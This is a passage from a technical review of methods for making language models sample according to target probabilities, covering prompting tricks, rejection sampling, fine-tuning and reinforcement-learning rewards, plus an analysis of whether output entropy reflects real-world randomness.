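The randomness comes from ordinary decoding. When a model answers "heads" directly, one very uneven choice may determine the result. When it first writes a string and derives the answer from it, the result depends on dozens of choices, and the model is probably less biased between characters than between heads and tails.

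### How uneven characters can give an even result

The characters don't have to be uniformly random. Suppose each character's code is odd with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the sum of n codes is even is

½ + ½(1 − 2p)ⁿ.

If 40% of character codes are odd, the sum is even 60% of the time with one character, 52% with two and 50.4% with three. If only 10% of codes are odd, the sum of 24 characters is still even 50.2% of the time. The bias shrinks because each additional character can turn an even sum into an odd one or the reverse.

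Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for more options. If the number of options M is a prime number and the characters are independent, the TV distance from a uniform choice is at most

½√(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ),

where dᵢ is the TV distance between the ith character's remainder and a uniform one. Every character with a distance below ½ reduces the bound. With two options, a character that is always the same has a distance of exactly ½ and contributes nothing.

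It also matters whether the characters are independent of each other. If a model wrote every character twice, the sum of the codes would always be even, even if it chose each pair at random. But in 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, knowing whether one code was odd barely helped predict whether the next one was.

A second theorem allows characters to depend on earlier ones, as long as none is too predictable. But it assumes a hash function drawn at random from a suitable family, whereas the model chooses its own and can choose badly. In the rolling hash above, 256 and 100 are both multiples of 4, so the final number's remainder after division by 4 depends only on the last character, even though the calculation uses every character. If every string ended in "1", as in the example, the chance of heads would be 32% instead of 30%, even if the rest of the string were random.

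Using only part of the string can bias the result much more. Of 1,000 strings that QwQ-32B wrote for fair coin flips, 947 began with "7". In 50 responses, the model used only the first character to decide. That character was "7" in 45 of them, which gave 43 tails and 2 heads.

### How well the strings work

Misaki and Akiba tested five models on several targets, including a 30/70 coin and a choice among nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others 8% each. They made 100 calls per test and repeated each test ten times. The table gives average TV distances.

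| Model | 30/70, plain prompt | 30/70, string | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |

A perfect sampler's distance would average about 0.04 on the coin and 0.105 on the nine options, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came close to that. GPT-4o and o4-mini improved but still had clear errors. The only result that got worse was QwQ-32B's on the fair coin, where the distance rose from 0.050 to 0.066.

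String length had a large effect. With eight characters, DeepSeek-R1's distance on the nine options was 0.446, hardly better than with no string. It fell to 0.222 with 16 characters and 0.141 with 24, then rose to 0.264 with 128. A longer string contains more randomness, so the rise at 128 probably comes from mistakes in the longer calculation, as Misaki and Akiba suggest.

Longer reasoning may also help. A 32-billion-parameter model forced to reason for longer produced more uniform random whole numbers from 0 to 127. Its strings also became more complex, even at a temperature of 0. But at that temperature a second call with the same prompt should give the same string, so the added complexity doesn't make the output unpredictable.

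Small models gained less. For Qwen3 models with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters, the method improved the match to unequal targets but increased the divergence from a fair coin about fivefold. Continuous targets were also harder. When DeepSeek-R1 made 100 draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the largest gap between its CDF and the correct one averaged 0.187 with the method and 0.220 with a plain prompt. A perfect sampler would average about 0.09, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects gaps above roughly 0.14.

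The method did well in rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that looked for patterns in past moves. DeepSeek-R1's average score over matches of 100 games was close to zero, the expected score for random play. It scored lower when the prompt told it to play an equilibrium strategy but didn't ask for a string.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, split the randomness between a program and the model. Their method adapts rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a target distribution P using draws from another distribution Q. A program draws a proposal x from Q and accepts it with probability

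A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x)),

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x) for any outcome. After a rejection, the program draws a new proposal.

To simulate a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, a program can draw proposals from a fair coin. The ratios of target to proposal probability are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for heads and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for tails, so M, the larger ratio, is 1.4. The program accepts every tails and 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, of heads. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts about 50 tails and 21 heads, so heads make up 21/71, or about 30%, of the accepted answers. On average, it needs 1.4 proposals for each accepted answer.

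In verbalized rejection sampling, a program still draws the proposal, but a language model decides whether to accept it. The prompt describes both distributions and the proposed outcome, and the model reasons before answering T or F. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 101 coins with probabilities from 0 to 1, collecting 100 accepted flips for each. Averaged over four ways of describing the coins, Llama 3.1 70B's mean TV distance fell from 0.196 with direct requests to 0.060 with this method. A perfect sampler would score about 0.03. GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B also improved, and in most cases the error fell by more than half.

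Rewording the direct request had less reliable effects. Llama's distance was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 0.12 with the best wording, which gave the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed between models.

### Why a biased decision can still help

The improvement is puzzling because accepting or rejecting is itself a random choice with stated probabilities, which is the task the models fail at. Part of the explanation is that only one of the two outcomes requires a random decision. In the example, the model should always accept tails, and the models did well in cases where the decision was certain.

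An error in the other decision also shrinks in the final result. If the model accepts heads with probability a and always accepts tails, the final probability of heads is a/(1 + a). In the example, a should be 0.43. If the model accepts only 33% of heads, the coin lands heads 25% of the time instead of 30%, so an error of ten percentage points in the decision becomes an error of five in the result. For small errors and a target probability p of up to one half, the error is multiplied by about (1 − p)². This factor is 0.25 for a fair coin but close to 1 for a very rare outcome, where the error barely shrinks.

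The program's coin would help even if the model never randomized. A model that always makes the more likely decision would, when asked directly, always give the more likely side, and its average TV distance over all possible coins would be 0.25. If it judged the program's proposals instead, it would reject every heads when heads should come up less than a third of the time, and accept every proposal when the target is between one third and two thirds. Its average distance would then be about 0.14. For the 30% coin, however, it would never return heads, so it would do no better than when asked directly. Llama's 0.060 is well below 0.14, so Llama must have varied its decisions in a useful way.

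To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the algorithm, Xiao and colleagues kept the rejection-sampling prompt but always proposed the same outcome, choosing the distributions so that the correct acceptance probability matched each target. This removed the program's randomness, but Llama's distance still fell to 0.117, which accounts for more than half of the total improvement. The model usually left M out of its calculation. Telling it to include M corrected the calculation but increased the distance to 0.183 with the fixed proposal and 0.073 with random ones. Xiao and colleagues credit the algorithm for most of the benefit. This holds when the prompt explains M, but with the original prompt, the wording mattered about as much as the algorithm.

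The method has little practical use for a simple coin, since a program that can flip a fair coin can also flip a biased one. It also needs more model calls when the proposal matches the target poorly. With uniform proposals for the nine-option target above, M is 0.36/(1/9), so each accepted answer takes 3.24 model calls on average.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, prompts a model for several answers and their probabilities in one response. A typical prompt requests five short stories about a bear, each with a numerical probability. A program can then draw one of the five, so the model only has to supply the stories and their probabilities.

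The method follows from the paper's argument that post-training favors typical text. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, and a request for a list gets a typical list. A request for jokes with probabilities should therefore get a typical distribution, which may be close to what the base model learned. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Direct requests mostly returned a few states, such as California and Texas. However, frequencies in training text are the wrong target for a user who wants each state equally often.

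In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests, with larger gains for more capable models. That comparison counted all the candidates as responses, so it doesn't show whether the stated probabilities were any good, and the candidates may matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that *Verbalized Sampling* performs about as well as simply asking for many answers. On simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, requesting probabilities changed coverage of the valid answers from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

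The program can draw only from the answers the model lists. If five candidates have stated probabilities that add up to 0.6, the program has to rescale them, and it never draws the answers that make up the other 40%. Longer lists would reduce this loss, but Zhang and colleagues found that the quality of the answers drops if the list is too long. The method also depends on accurate stated probabilities, which small models often can't supply. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Arabi and colleagues found that the method removed only 12% of the excess TV distance on 100 targets. Choosing the best temperature separately for each target, which requires knowing the correct distribution, removed 19%.

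### Cost, reliability and the list of outcomes

The methods differ in where the random bits come from and in what someone has to know beforehand:

| Method | Source of random bits | Must the outcomes be known? | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number in the prompt | Calling program | Yes, for exact probabilities | Reasoning to convert the number |
| Code tool | Generator in the sandbox | Yes, for exact probabilities | Writing and running code |
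| String Seed of Thought | Decoding | Yes, for exact probabilities | A string and a calculation |
| Verbalized rejection sampling | Program and decoding | Yes | Repeated calls after rejections |
| Verbalized Sampling | Program that draws from the list | No, the model lists them | Several candidates for one answer |

When the probabilities are known, letting a program draw the answer takes less compute and is more reliable than any of these methods. If the model has to make the choice, the next simplest option is to put a fresh random number in the prompt, provided the model is large enough to convert it into a choice. String Seed of Thought is useful when a user can change only the prompt. It takes one call to the model, so many requests can run in parallel, whereas using a tool requires at least one more exchange.

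For open-ended requests, an outside generator can supply a seed but can't choose the answer itself. Misaki and Akiba compared several methods on 100 such requests from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts how many of a model's responses are meaningfully different. In eight calls, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 4.7 different answers with an ordinary prompt, 6.2 when it generated its own string as a seed, 6.0 with a random string in the prompt, and 5.7 with random number tools. The tools did worse partly because the model often called them with the wrong name or arguments.

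In one published example, a model used a string to make choices for a fable about a lemur and a light bulb. The codes of the string's first five characters added up to 396, which is divisible by 3, so the model chose the first of three settings, an urban alley. Other parts of the string determined the lemur's character, the state of the bulb, the conflict and the moral. Several separate choices can produce many combinations, but the model's preferences still determine the options for each choice.

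Baldelli and colleagues object that prompting methods add computation to every call and depend on how the prompt is worded. With String Seed of Thought, a model may write dozens of characters and work through their codes to give a one-word answer to a coin flip.

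## Training a model to match a target distribution

Seeds and special prompts leave the network's probabilities unchanged, but training can correct them. Ordinary post-training tends to concentrate probability on a few answers because it demonstrates or rewards one answer at a time. Training a model to sample from a target distribution therefore requires a signal that describes the whole distribution.

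*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* introduced such a signal in 2024. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the full set of valid answers to a prompt, with the loss

−Σ p(y) log P(y), summed over all valid answers y,

where p(y) is the target probability of an answer and P(y) is the probability that the model writes exactly that text. The loss is lowest when the two match. For a fair coin, it is 1.20 if the model gives heads 90% of the time and 0.69, the minimum, if it gives heads half the time.

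In the training tasks, the model had to generate numbers, dates, fruits, countries, occupations and baby names. Baldelli and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, note that every target in the released data is uniform. A model trained on these data learns to spread its answers evenly over a list, but it is never trained to give one answer three times as often as another.

### From whole answers to tokens

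Baldelli and colleagues developed Calibration Fine-Tuning for targets with other shapes. They prompt the model for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, so a program can calculate the target probability of every answer. Because the model writes its answer token by token, the program also has to calculate a target for each token.

Suppose the valid answers are 7, 42 and 47, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and each digit is one token. The answers form a tree that first branches into 7, which leads to one answer, and 4, which leads to two answers with a combined probability of 0.5.

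| Text so far | Target for the next token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7: 50%, 4: 50% |
| 4 | 2: 50%, 7: 50% |
| 7, 42 or 47 | End of answer: 100% |

Multiplying along a path gives back the probability of the whole answer, for example 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for 42. In general, if s is the text so far, the target for the next token v is

q(v | s) = (probability of all answers that begin with s and then v) / (probability of all answers that begin with s).

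The tree depends on how the model splits text into tokens. If 42 and 47 were single tokens, the tree would have only one branching point, with targets of 50%, 25% and 25%.

In the soft-target version of the method, a program draws an answer from the target distribution and follows its path through the tree. At each step, it measures the KL divergence between the token targets and the model's probabilities. If the model gives 7 a probability of 90% and 4 a probability of 10%, the divergence at the first step is

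0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51,

and it reaches zero only when both probabilities are 50%. The loss is the average over the path. Even when the drawn answer is 42, the first step tells the model that 7 should have had half of the probability.

The hard-target version trains the model only on the drawn answers. An example that ends in 42 raises the probability of 42 as if it were the only correct answer. The model learns the right proportions only from many examples, about half of which end in 7. The researchers used 32 draws per prompt. With a 50% target for 7, the number of sevens would typically differ from 16 by two or three, so the proportions for any single prompt are slightly off. These errors partly cancel across the 1,988 training prompts.

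Hard-target training took about ten times as many steps as soft-target training, though both took little compute. The median training time on four A100 processors was about 18 minutes for hard targets and 2 minutes for soft ones. When the researchers trained four of the models on soft targets for about as many steps as on hard targets, the models sampled about equally well after either method.

### Twelve models, before and after

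Baldelli and colleagues tuned 12 chat models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only small added matrices called LoRA adapters. The training prompts covered 24 families of distributions, and another 12 families appeared only in the tests. For each test prompt, the researchers made 1,000 separate calls.

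For most models, the Wasserstein-1 distance relative to the target's width fell by a factor of two to four. The table shows four of them on the 12 new families:

| Model | Before tuning | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.247 | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

Before tuning, a few extremely large numbers roughly doubled GPT-OSS's error. In one test, where the correct average was 1, the model returned a number on the order of 10³¹.

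For a normal distribution, a model that always replied with the mean would have an error of about 0.24, and a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.01 with 1,000 draws. Before tuning, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B were therefore about as far from their targets as a constant answer would be. Tuning greatly reduced their error but left them well short of perfect. Results were mostly better when the distribution family had appeared in training and only the parameters were new. In that case, Qwen3 14B's error fell from 0.227 to 0.074 with soft targets and to 0.053 with hard ones.

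Even when the researchers picked the best of seven temperatures for each prompt after seeing the results, ten of the 12 models did worse than both of their tuned versions. String Seed of Thought helped some models. On half of the new families, it reduced Qwen3 14B's error from 0.246 to 0.164, while soft-target training reduced it to 0.085. But only 60% of Qwen3 14B's replies with String Seed of Thought contained a valid number, and the limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut off some of the longer calculations.

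### Cities, weekdays and arithmetic

Training on numbers also led most of the models to give more varied answers to requests that had nothing to do with numbers. Baldelli and colleagues sent each model 102 requests, such as "Name a random city", 100 times each. For eight of the 12 models, the share of different answers rose significantly, usually by a factor of two to seven. The next table compares this gain with accuracy on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Each cell gives the results before tuning, after tuning with soft targets, and after tuning with hard targets.

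| Model | Different answers | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23% → 39% / 30% | 69% → 48% / 68% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11% → 49% / 36% | 86% → 90% / 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7% → 32% / 21% | 90% → 89% / 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36% → 73% / 77% | 62% → 2% / 3% |

Tuning can make a model's answers more varied without giving them the right probabilities. When Qwen3 14B was prompted for a random day of the week before tuning, 80% of its answers were Wednesday. After tuning, the most frequent day still made up about 40% of its answers, compared with the 14% expected if every day were equally likely.

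Both Llama models' answers became less varied. With soft targets, the 3-billion-parameter model's share of different answers fell from 36% to 19%, even though its first-token probabilities became more spread out. The number of likely first tokens can therefore be a misleading measure of how varied a model's full answers are.

Some of the added variety came from mistakes. When asked for an African capital, the soft-target version of Qwen3 14B once called Lagos the capital of Nigeria, which it has not been since 1991. The hard-target version of GPT-OSS recommended a "Honda Escape", although the Escape is a Ford. Both methods raised NoveltyBench's combined score for variety and quality for eight of the 12 models. GPT-OSS gave more distinct answers, but its combined score fell from 3.79 to 2.18 with soft targets and to 2.62 with hard ones.

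The effect on multiple-choice tests was also mixed. A model writing these tests must spread the correct answers evenly over A to D while meeting several other requirements. Soft-target training brought the answers closer to an even spread, reducing the TV distance from 0.28 to 0.18 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.17 to 0.06 for GPT-OSS. However, the share of GPT-OSS's replies that were complete questions in the required format fell from 100% to 21%.

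The researchers suggest that arithmetic suffered because the models trained on short answers without reasoning and then reasoned too little on other tasks. This explanation fits GPT-OSS, which normally reasons at length, better than it fits Qwen3 1.7B. Soft-target training with about ten times as many steps, and so with far more short answers, left Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy at its original 69%. The damage varies so much between models that anyone who uses the method has to test for it.

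### Training on samples alone

The soft-target method needs the probability of every valid answer. Hard-target training needs only answers sampled from the target distribution. For example, each survey respondent's answer is a draw from the population, so developers can fine-tune a model on individual answers without calculating the percentage of people who gave each one. They can also fine-tune on the percentages instead, but only for questions that enough people have answered.

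Sorensen and colleagues' Spectrum Tuning is supervised fine-tuning on samples, aimed mainly at covering the valid answers. The accompanying tasks, called the Spectrum Suite, range from coins and urns to opinions in different countries and readers' book preferences. A model trained on such a mixture can't learn a single degree of randomness for every task, because a biased coin needs less variety than the opinions of a divided population.

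When training uses only one or two samples per prompt, a model that memorizes them will repeat a single answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. To learn a distribution, it has to generalize across similar prompts, which requires many prompts and stopping training before it memorizes the samples. Neither Baldelli and colleagues nor the later work on reinforcement learning compared its method with Spectrum Tuning, so it is unknown which works better.

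### Why one score for the group gives no signal

Another approach is reinforcement learning, commonly with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and each response receives a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

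A response to a mathematics problem can be scored on its own, but coin flips can only be judged right or wrong as a group. Giving every response the same score, based on the group's TV distance from the target, provides no training signal once the group's average score is subtracted. Suppose the target is 70% heads, and ten responses contain nine heads and one tail. The TV distance is 0.2, so every response receives −0.2. The average is also −0.2, so all ten advantages are zero, and the model does not learn to produce more tails.

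Arabi and colleagues tried to fix this by dividing 256 responses into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. This produces nonzero advantages, but a tail still gets the same credit as every head in its subgroup. On most of the training targets, the median TV distance was 0.55 after 600 steps, no better than at the start.

The repaired reward also has a systematic error, because even a perfect sampler's tally differs from the target by chance. In the researchers' example, one outcome has a probability of 90% and 64 rare outcomes share the other 10%. With 64 draws, a perfect sampler's expected distance is 0.106. A model that always gives the common outcome has a distance of exactly 0.100, so it would receive a higher reward on average than the perfect sampler.

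### The witness advantage

To give each response its own signal, Arabi and colleagues start from the squared distance between the outcome distribution π and the target q:

D = Σ (π(x) − q(x))².

If the probability of outcome x rises slightly, D changes by 2(π(x) − q(x)) times the increase. To reduce D, training should therefore push each outcome's probability with a strength of 2(q(x) − π(x)), which is positive for outcomes the model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often.

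The program doesn't know π(x), but it can estimate it from the group. For response i with outcome xᵢ, let fᵢ be the share of the other responses that have the same outcome. The witness advantage is

Aᵢ = 2(q(xᵢ) − fᵢ).

The estimate leaves out response i because a response always matches itself. Including it would make every outcome look more common than it is and push the model towards fewer outcomes. The name comes from the witness function in statistics, which shows where two distributions differ.

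The advantage gives the right training direction on average. Because the other responses are independent of response i, the expected value of fᵢ is π(xᵢ). Training moves the network's weights in the direction ∇log π(xᵢ), multiplied by the advantage, and the expected step is

Σ π(x) × 2(q(x) − π(x)) × ∇log π(x) = Σ 2(q(x) − π(x)) ∇π(x) = −∇D,

since π(x) ∇log π(x) equals ∇π(x). On average, each step therefore reduces the distance to the target as directly as possible.

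With the same ten coin flips as before, each head sees eight heads among the other nine responses, and the tail sees no other tails:

| | Each of the nine heads | The one tail |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Share among the other nine | 0.89 | 0 |
| Advantage | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| After subtracting the average (−0.28) | −0.10 | 0.88 |

Heads become less likely and tails more likely, as they should.

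Subtracting the average, which GRPO always does, slightly biases the model towards the more likely answer. The bias is negligible in large groups. By the researchers' formula, training on a target of 70% heads and 30% tails would settle at about 70.3% heads with groups of 64, and at 72.5% with groups of ten.

The other, more serious side effect is that a unanimous group gives no signal, even though the model is wrong. If all ten responses are heads, each has an advantage of 2(0.7 − 1) = −0.6. The average is also −0.6, so subtracting it makes every advantage zero.

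This matters most for the models that most need the training. If a model gives tails 1% of the time, about 47% of groups of 64 contain at least one. But GPT-4o gave one answer a probability of about 1 in 2.5 million when the target was 30%. At that rate, only about one group in 39,000 would contain the answer, and a main training run by Arabi and colleagues used 2,400 groups. Training on other prompts first might make such a model's answers more varied, but nobody has tested this. Soft-target training avoids the problem because the target includes the missing answer whether or not the model ever produces it.

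The size of the advantage matters as well as its sign. A simplified reward that depended only on whether a response was too rare or too common, not by how much, did about as well as the full reward on most targets but failed on those with many rare outcomes. In groups of 64, an outcome with a target probability of 0.1% looks too rare whenever no other response has it, so the simplified reward keeps raising its probability until it reaches about 1.1%. On training targets with many rare outcomes, the median TV distance ended at 0.60 with the simplified reward and 0.10 with the full one.

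### Results on a small model

Arabi and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small model whose probability lists had been very poor. They used 80 target distributions from five families, including biased coins and Poisson distributions. A main run took about an hour on one graphics processor. For comparison, they trained the same model with a cross-entropy loss like the one in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions*. The error in the table is the median excess TV distance. The first two rows leave out the Zipf family, which has many rare outcomes.

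| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy training came closer to the target on familiar families. The witness advantage did slightly better on new ones, but the difference is too small to show which method transfers better. When the researchers changed the training prompts to list the valid outcomes, as the test prompts did, the witness advantage's result on new families worsened from 0.376 to 0.447.

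The difference in general ability is much larger, but it may come from the training settings rather than the loss. The cross-entropy run used a learning rate five times as high, had no penalty for moving away from the original model and changed all the weights. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't tune it to preserve other abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained only adapters, for at most 50 steps, and reported little change on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Baldelli and colleagues' supervised methods slightly improved MMLU scores on average. Supervised training can evidently preserve general ability much better than this comparison suggests.

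An average excess TV of 0.376 is still a large error, and the error varied widely between families. It fell from 0.606 to 0.139 on the logarithmic series, whose probabilities fall steadily as the value increases from 1, like those of the geometric distributions in the training set. It barely changed, from 0.615 to 0.623, on the number of boxes left empty when balls land in them at random.

The results were much better on tasks with at most six options and their probabilities written in the prompt. Arabi and colleagues ran a separate training on 1,600 prompts about drawing colored balls from an urn or answering an opinion question as people in a given country do. They tested the model on new prompts of both kinds and on readers' book preferences, which hadn't appeared in training:

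| Task | Untrained | Trained | Untrained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Opinions by country | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Urns and opinions, probabilities not stated | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

In the last row, the model had to infer the distribution from the balls in the urn or from its knowledge of the country. The error still fell by more than half, so the model had learned to do more than follow percentages in a prompt. For opinions, though, the result also depends on what the model knows about each country. This training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points, more than chance would explain.

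### Sampling or only flatter probabilities?

Most chat models vary their answers too little, so almost any training that flattened their probabilities would improve many of these scores. Several results show that the methods do more than flatten probabilities. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, which needs less randomness than a fair one, training with the witness advantage lowered the small model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%. When Arabi and colleagues instead rewarded valid answers and high entropy, without reference to the target, the error on new parameters rose from 0.483 to 0.730.

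Baldelli and colleagues found further evidence when they tested distributions with several peaks. None of the families used in training had more than one peak within its range, yet the tuned models matched mixtures of up to four peaks, at positions given in the prompt, much more closely than before tuning. Rewording the prompt hardly affected the larger models. Most models also predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, which suggests that tuning had not flattened all of their probabilities.

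The comparison with the 2024 method is especially informative because both methods aim for the same optimum and differ mainly in their training data. On new numerical families, Qwen3 14B's KL divergence from the target was 3.27 before tuning, 1.80 after training on the uniform lists and 0.31 after soft-target training on shaped distributions. When models were asked to choose evenly among items such as fruits or countries, in categories neither method had trained on, each method did better on two of the four models. Training on uniform lists taught models to spread their answers, but it was much less effective at teaching them to match other distributions. Part of the gap on the numerical families may come from the format, since the soft-target models had trained on similar requests for numbers.

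In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that would make language models produce a chosen next-token distribution, without changing the models' weights. Targets with very low or very high entropy were generally easier to approximate than those in between. Success at always giving the same answer or choosing evenly among options is therefore weak evidence that a model can produce a moderately uneven distribution.

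The main evidence against true sampling ability comes from an experiment that varied the number of training targets. Arabi and colleagues trained one copy of their model on a single geometric distribution and another on 240 targets from 15 families. Training reduced the median error on new families by 33% for both copies. But the copy trained on one target had mostly learned that distribution's shape. It did well on families with a similar shape, did worse than the untrained model on two others, and largely ignored the parameter in the prompt. A model can therefore improve its average error across families by reproducing one shape, without learning to sample in general.

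Even with five training families, the model's draws on the hardest binomial and Poisson targets had a standard deviation 7 to 15 times too large, as they had before training. The methods teach a model to follow stated probabilities when there are a few options, and to reproduce shapes close to those it has practiced. For an unfamiliar distribution, the model also has to calculate the probabilities, and more practice at sampling may not help a small model do that.

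### Larger models and free text

The largest model in these experiments had 27 billion parameters, but the main tests of the witness advantage used only a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Larger models could benefit more because they are better at working out the target. They could also be harder to train with the witness advantage if they assign so much probability to one answer that nearly every group is unanimous.

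It is also unclear whether the training works when a model reasons before answering. Baldelli and colleagues switched reasoning off, and Arabi and colleagues limited training responses to 24 tokens on the main tasks. Reasoning may settle the answer, so correct probabilities for direct answers might not carry over. Neither group followed this training with ordinary post-training, which could undo the correction if its rewards slightly favored one answer.

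Free text is harder because there is no complete list of answers with probabilities. Two responses to "Tell me a joke" will rarely match word for word, so the share of identical responses in a group is nearly always zero. Arabi and colleagues propose replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity and describing the target through example responses. The witness advantage would then become

A = 2 × (average similarity to the examples − average similarity to the other responses in the group).

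A joke would earn a positive advantage if it resembled the examples more than it resembled the model's other jokes. The researchers haven't tested this version. Its results would depend heavily on the measure of similarity, because two jokes with the same punchline but different characters could count as nearly identical or quite different.

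## What output entropy says about randomness in the world

Anyone who reads a model's output entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty infers that a question is open when the model spreads probability over many answers, and settled when it puts nearly all its probability on one answer. A question can be open because the event is random, people disagree, or several answers are right.

Chance devices are a good test of whether we can infer randomness in the world from a model's output entropy. The exact entropy of a fair die is easy to calculate, and current models can explain how dice work, so epistemic uncertainty should hardly affect the result. If the inference fails for dice, there is little reason to trust it for elections or medical prognoses, where nobody knows the true entropy.

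### Ten devices with a known entropy

Toney-Wails and Wails compared the two entropies for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. They told the models to reply with only the result, so that no earlier words in the reply could affect the probabilities. They averaged over five replies per prompt. The table shows seven of their ten devices. In each cell, the first number comes from the plain prompt and the second from a prompt with a cue such as "fair" or "randomly".

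| Device | True entropy, bits | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 0.0002 / 0.008 | 0.0001 / 0.02 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1.59 | 1.29 / 0.66 | 0.5 / 0.15 |
| Six-sided die | 2.58 | 0.28 / 0.45 | 1.24 / 1.16 |
| Roulette wheel | 5.25 | 3.39 / 3.34 | 2.04 / 2.1 |
| Shakespeare play | 5.29 | 0.89 / 2.98 | 0.14 / 1.1 |
| Playing card | 5.70 | 2.44 / 3.49 | 0.29 / 0.06 |
| Month and day | 8.51 | 2.85 / 3.8 | 0.87 / 1.04 |

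Every measured entropy is too low. An entropy of 0.0002 bits means that GPT-4.1 would answer tails about once in 90,000 calls, and calling the coin fair in the prompt raises this only to about once in 1,400. With the plain prompts, the entropy for rock-paper-scissors is thousands of times that for a coin flip, when the true ratio is 1.6. Adding "randomly" to the rock-paper-scissors prompt halved GPT-4.1's entropy, although the word should, if anything, raise it. Both models described the right distributions in conversation, so ignorance of the rules can't explain these errors.

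The figures for the larger devices are less reliable. The researchers could see only the 20 most probable tokens, so they treated everything else as a single "other" outcome. They expected this to lower the entropy slightly, but when there are many outcomes it can lower it much more. Suppose a model picked uniformly among 248 countries and each name was one token. The visible tokens would cover only 8% of the probability, and the calculated entropy would be 0.75 bits instead of 7.95. By this measure, a perfect sampler would look worse than GPT-4.1, which scored 3.0 to 3.5 bits when asked to throw a dart at a map.

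The strongest evidence therefore comes from the coin, the die and rock-paper-scissors, which have few outcomes. Even there, one of the DeepSeek figures looks wrong. The paper gives the model's average probability for its die roll as 30% with the plain prompt and 59% with the cue, yet all ten replies were 4. If those averages were right, ten identical replies would occur less than once in 5,000 trials.

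Lovering and colleagues made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, with 165,000 questions about drawing marbles. The correct probabilities had an average entropy of 0.81 bits, and all 12 chat models were below that. GPT-4o was 0.61 bits too low, while Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.11 bits too low. But both models' probabilities were an average Wasserstein distance of 0.40 from the correct ones, because Llama's had nearly the right amount of spread but often favored the wrong outcomes.

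### How people write about coins and how coins land

Errors like these would be possible even if training had worked perfectly. A base model learns by minimizing the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x),

where p(x) is how often x comes next in human text and q(x) is the model's probability for it. It is lowest when the model matches how people write about coins, whatever real coins do.

For example, suppose writers made up every coin flip in the training text and chose heads 80% of the time, about as often as people start an invented sequence with heads. A model that gives heads a probability of 80% would have an average loss of 0.72 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives it 50%, so training would push the model away from the fair coin. The model's output entropy of 0.72 bits would accurately measure the writers' habits.

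Nobody outside the companies knows what mixture of real and invented flips the models learned from. But how often a number appears in text does seem to affect the probabilities, even when it is irrelevant to the question. Base models made larger errors on the marble questions when one of the two numbers was much more common in text than the other, though this has no bearing on which marble is drawn. On questions about picking a number from a range, the effect was reversed.

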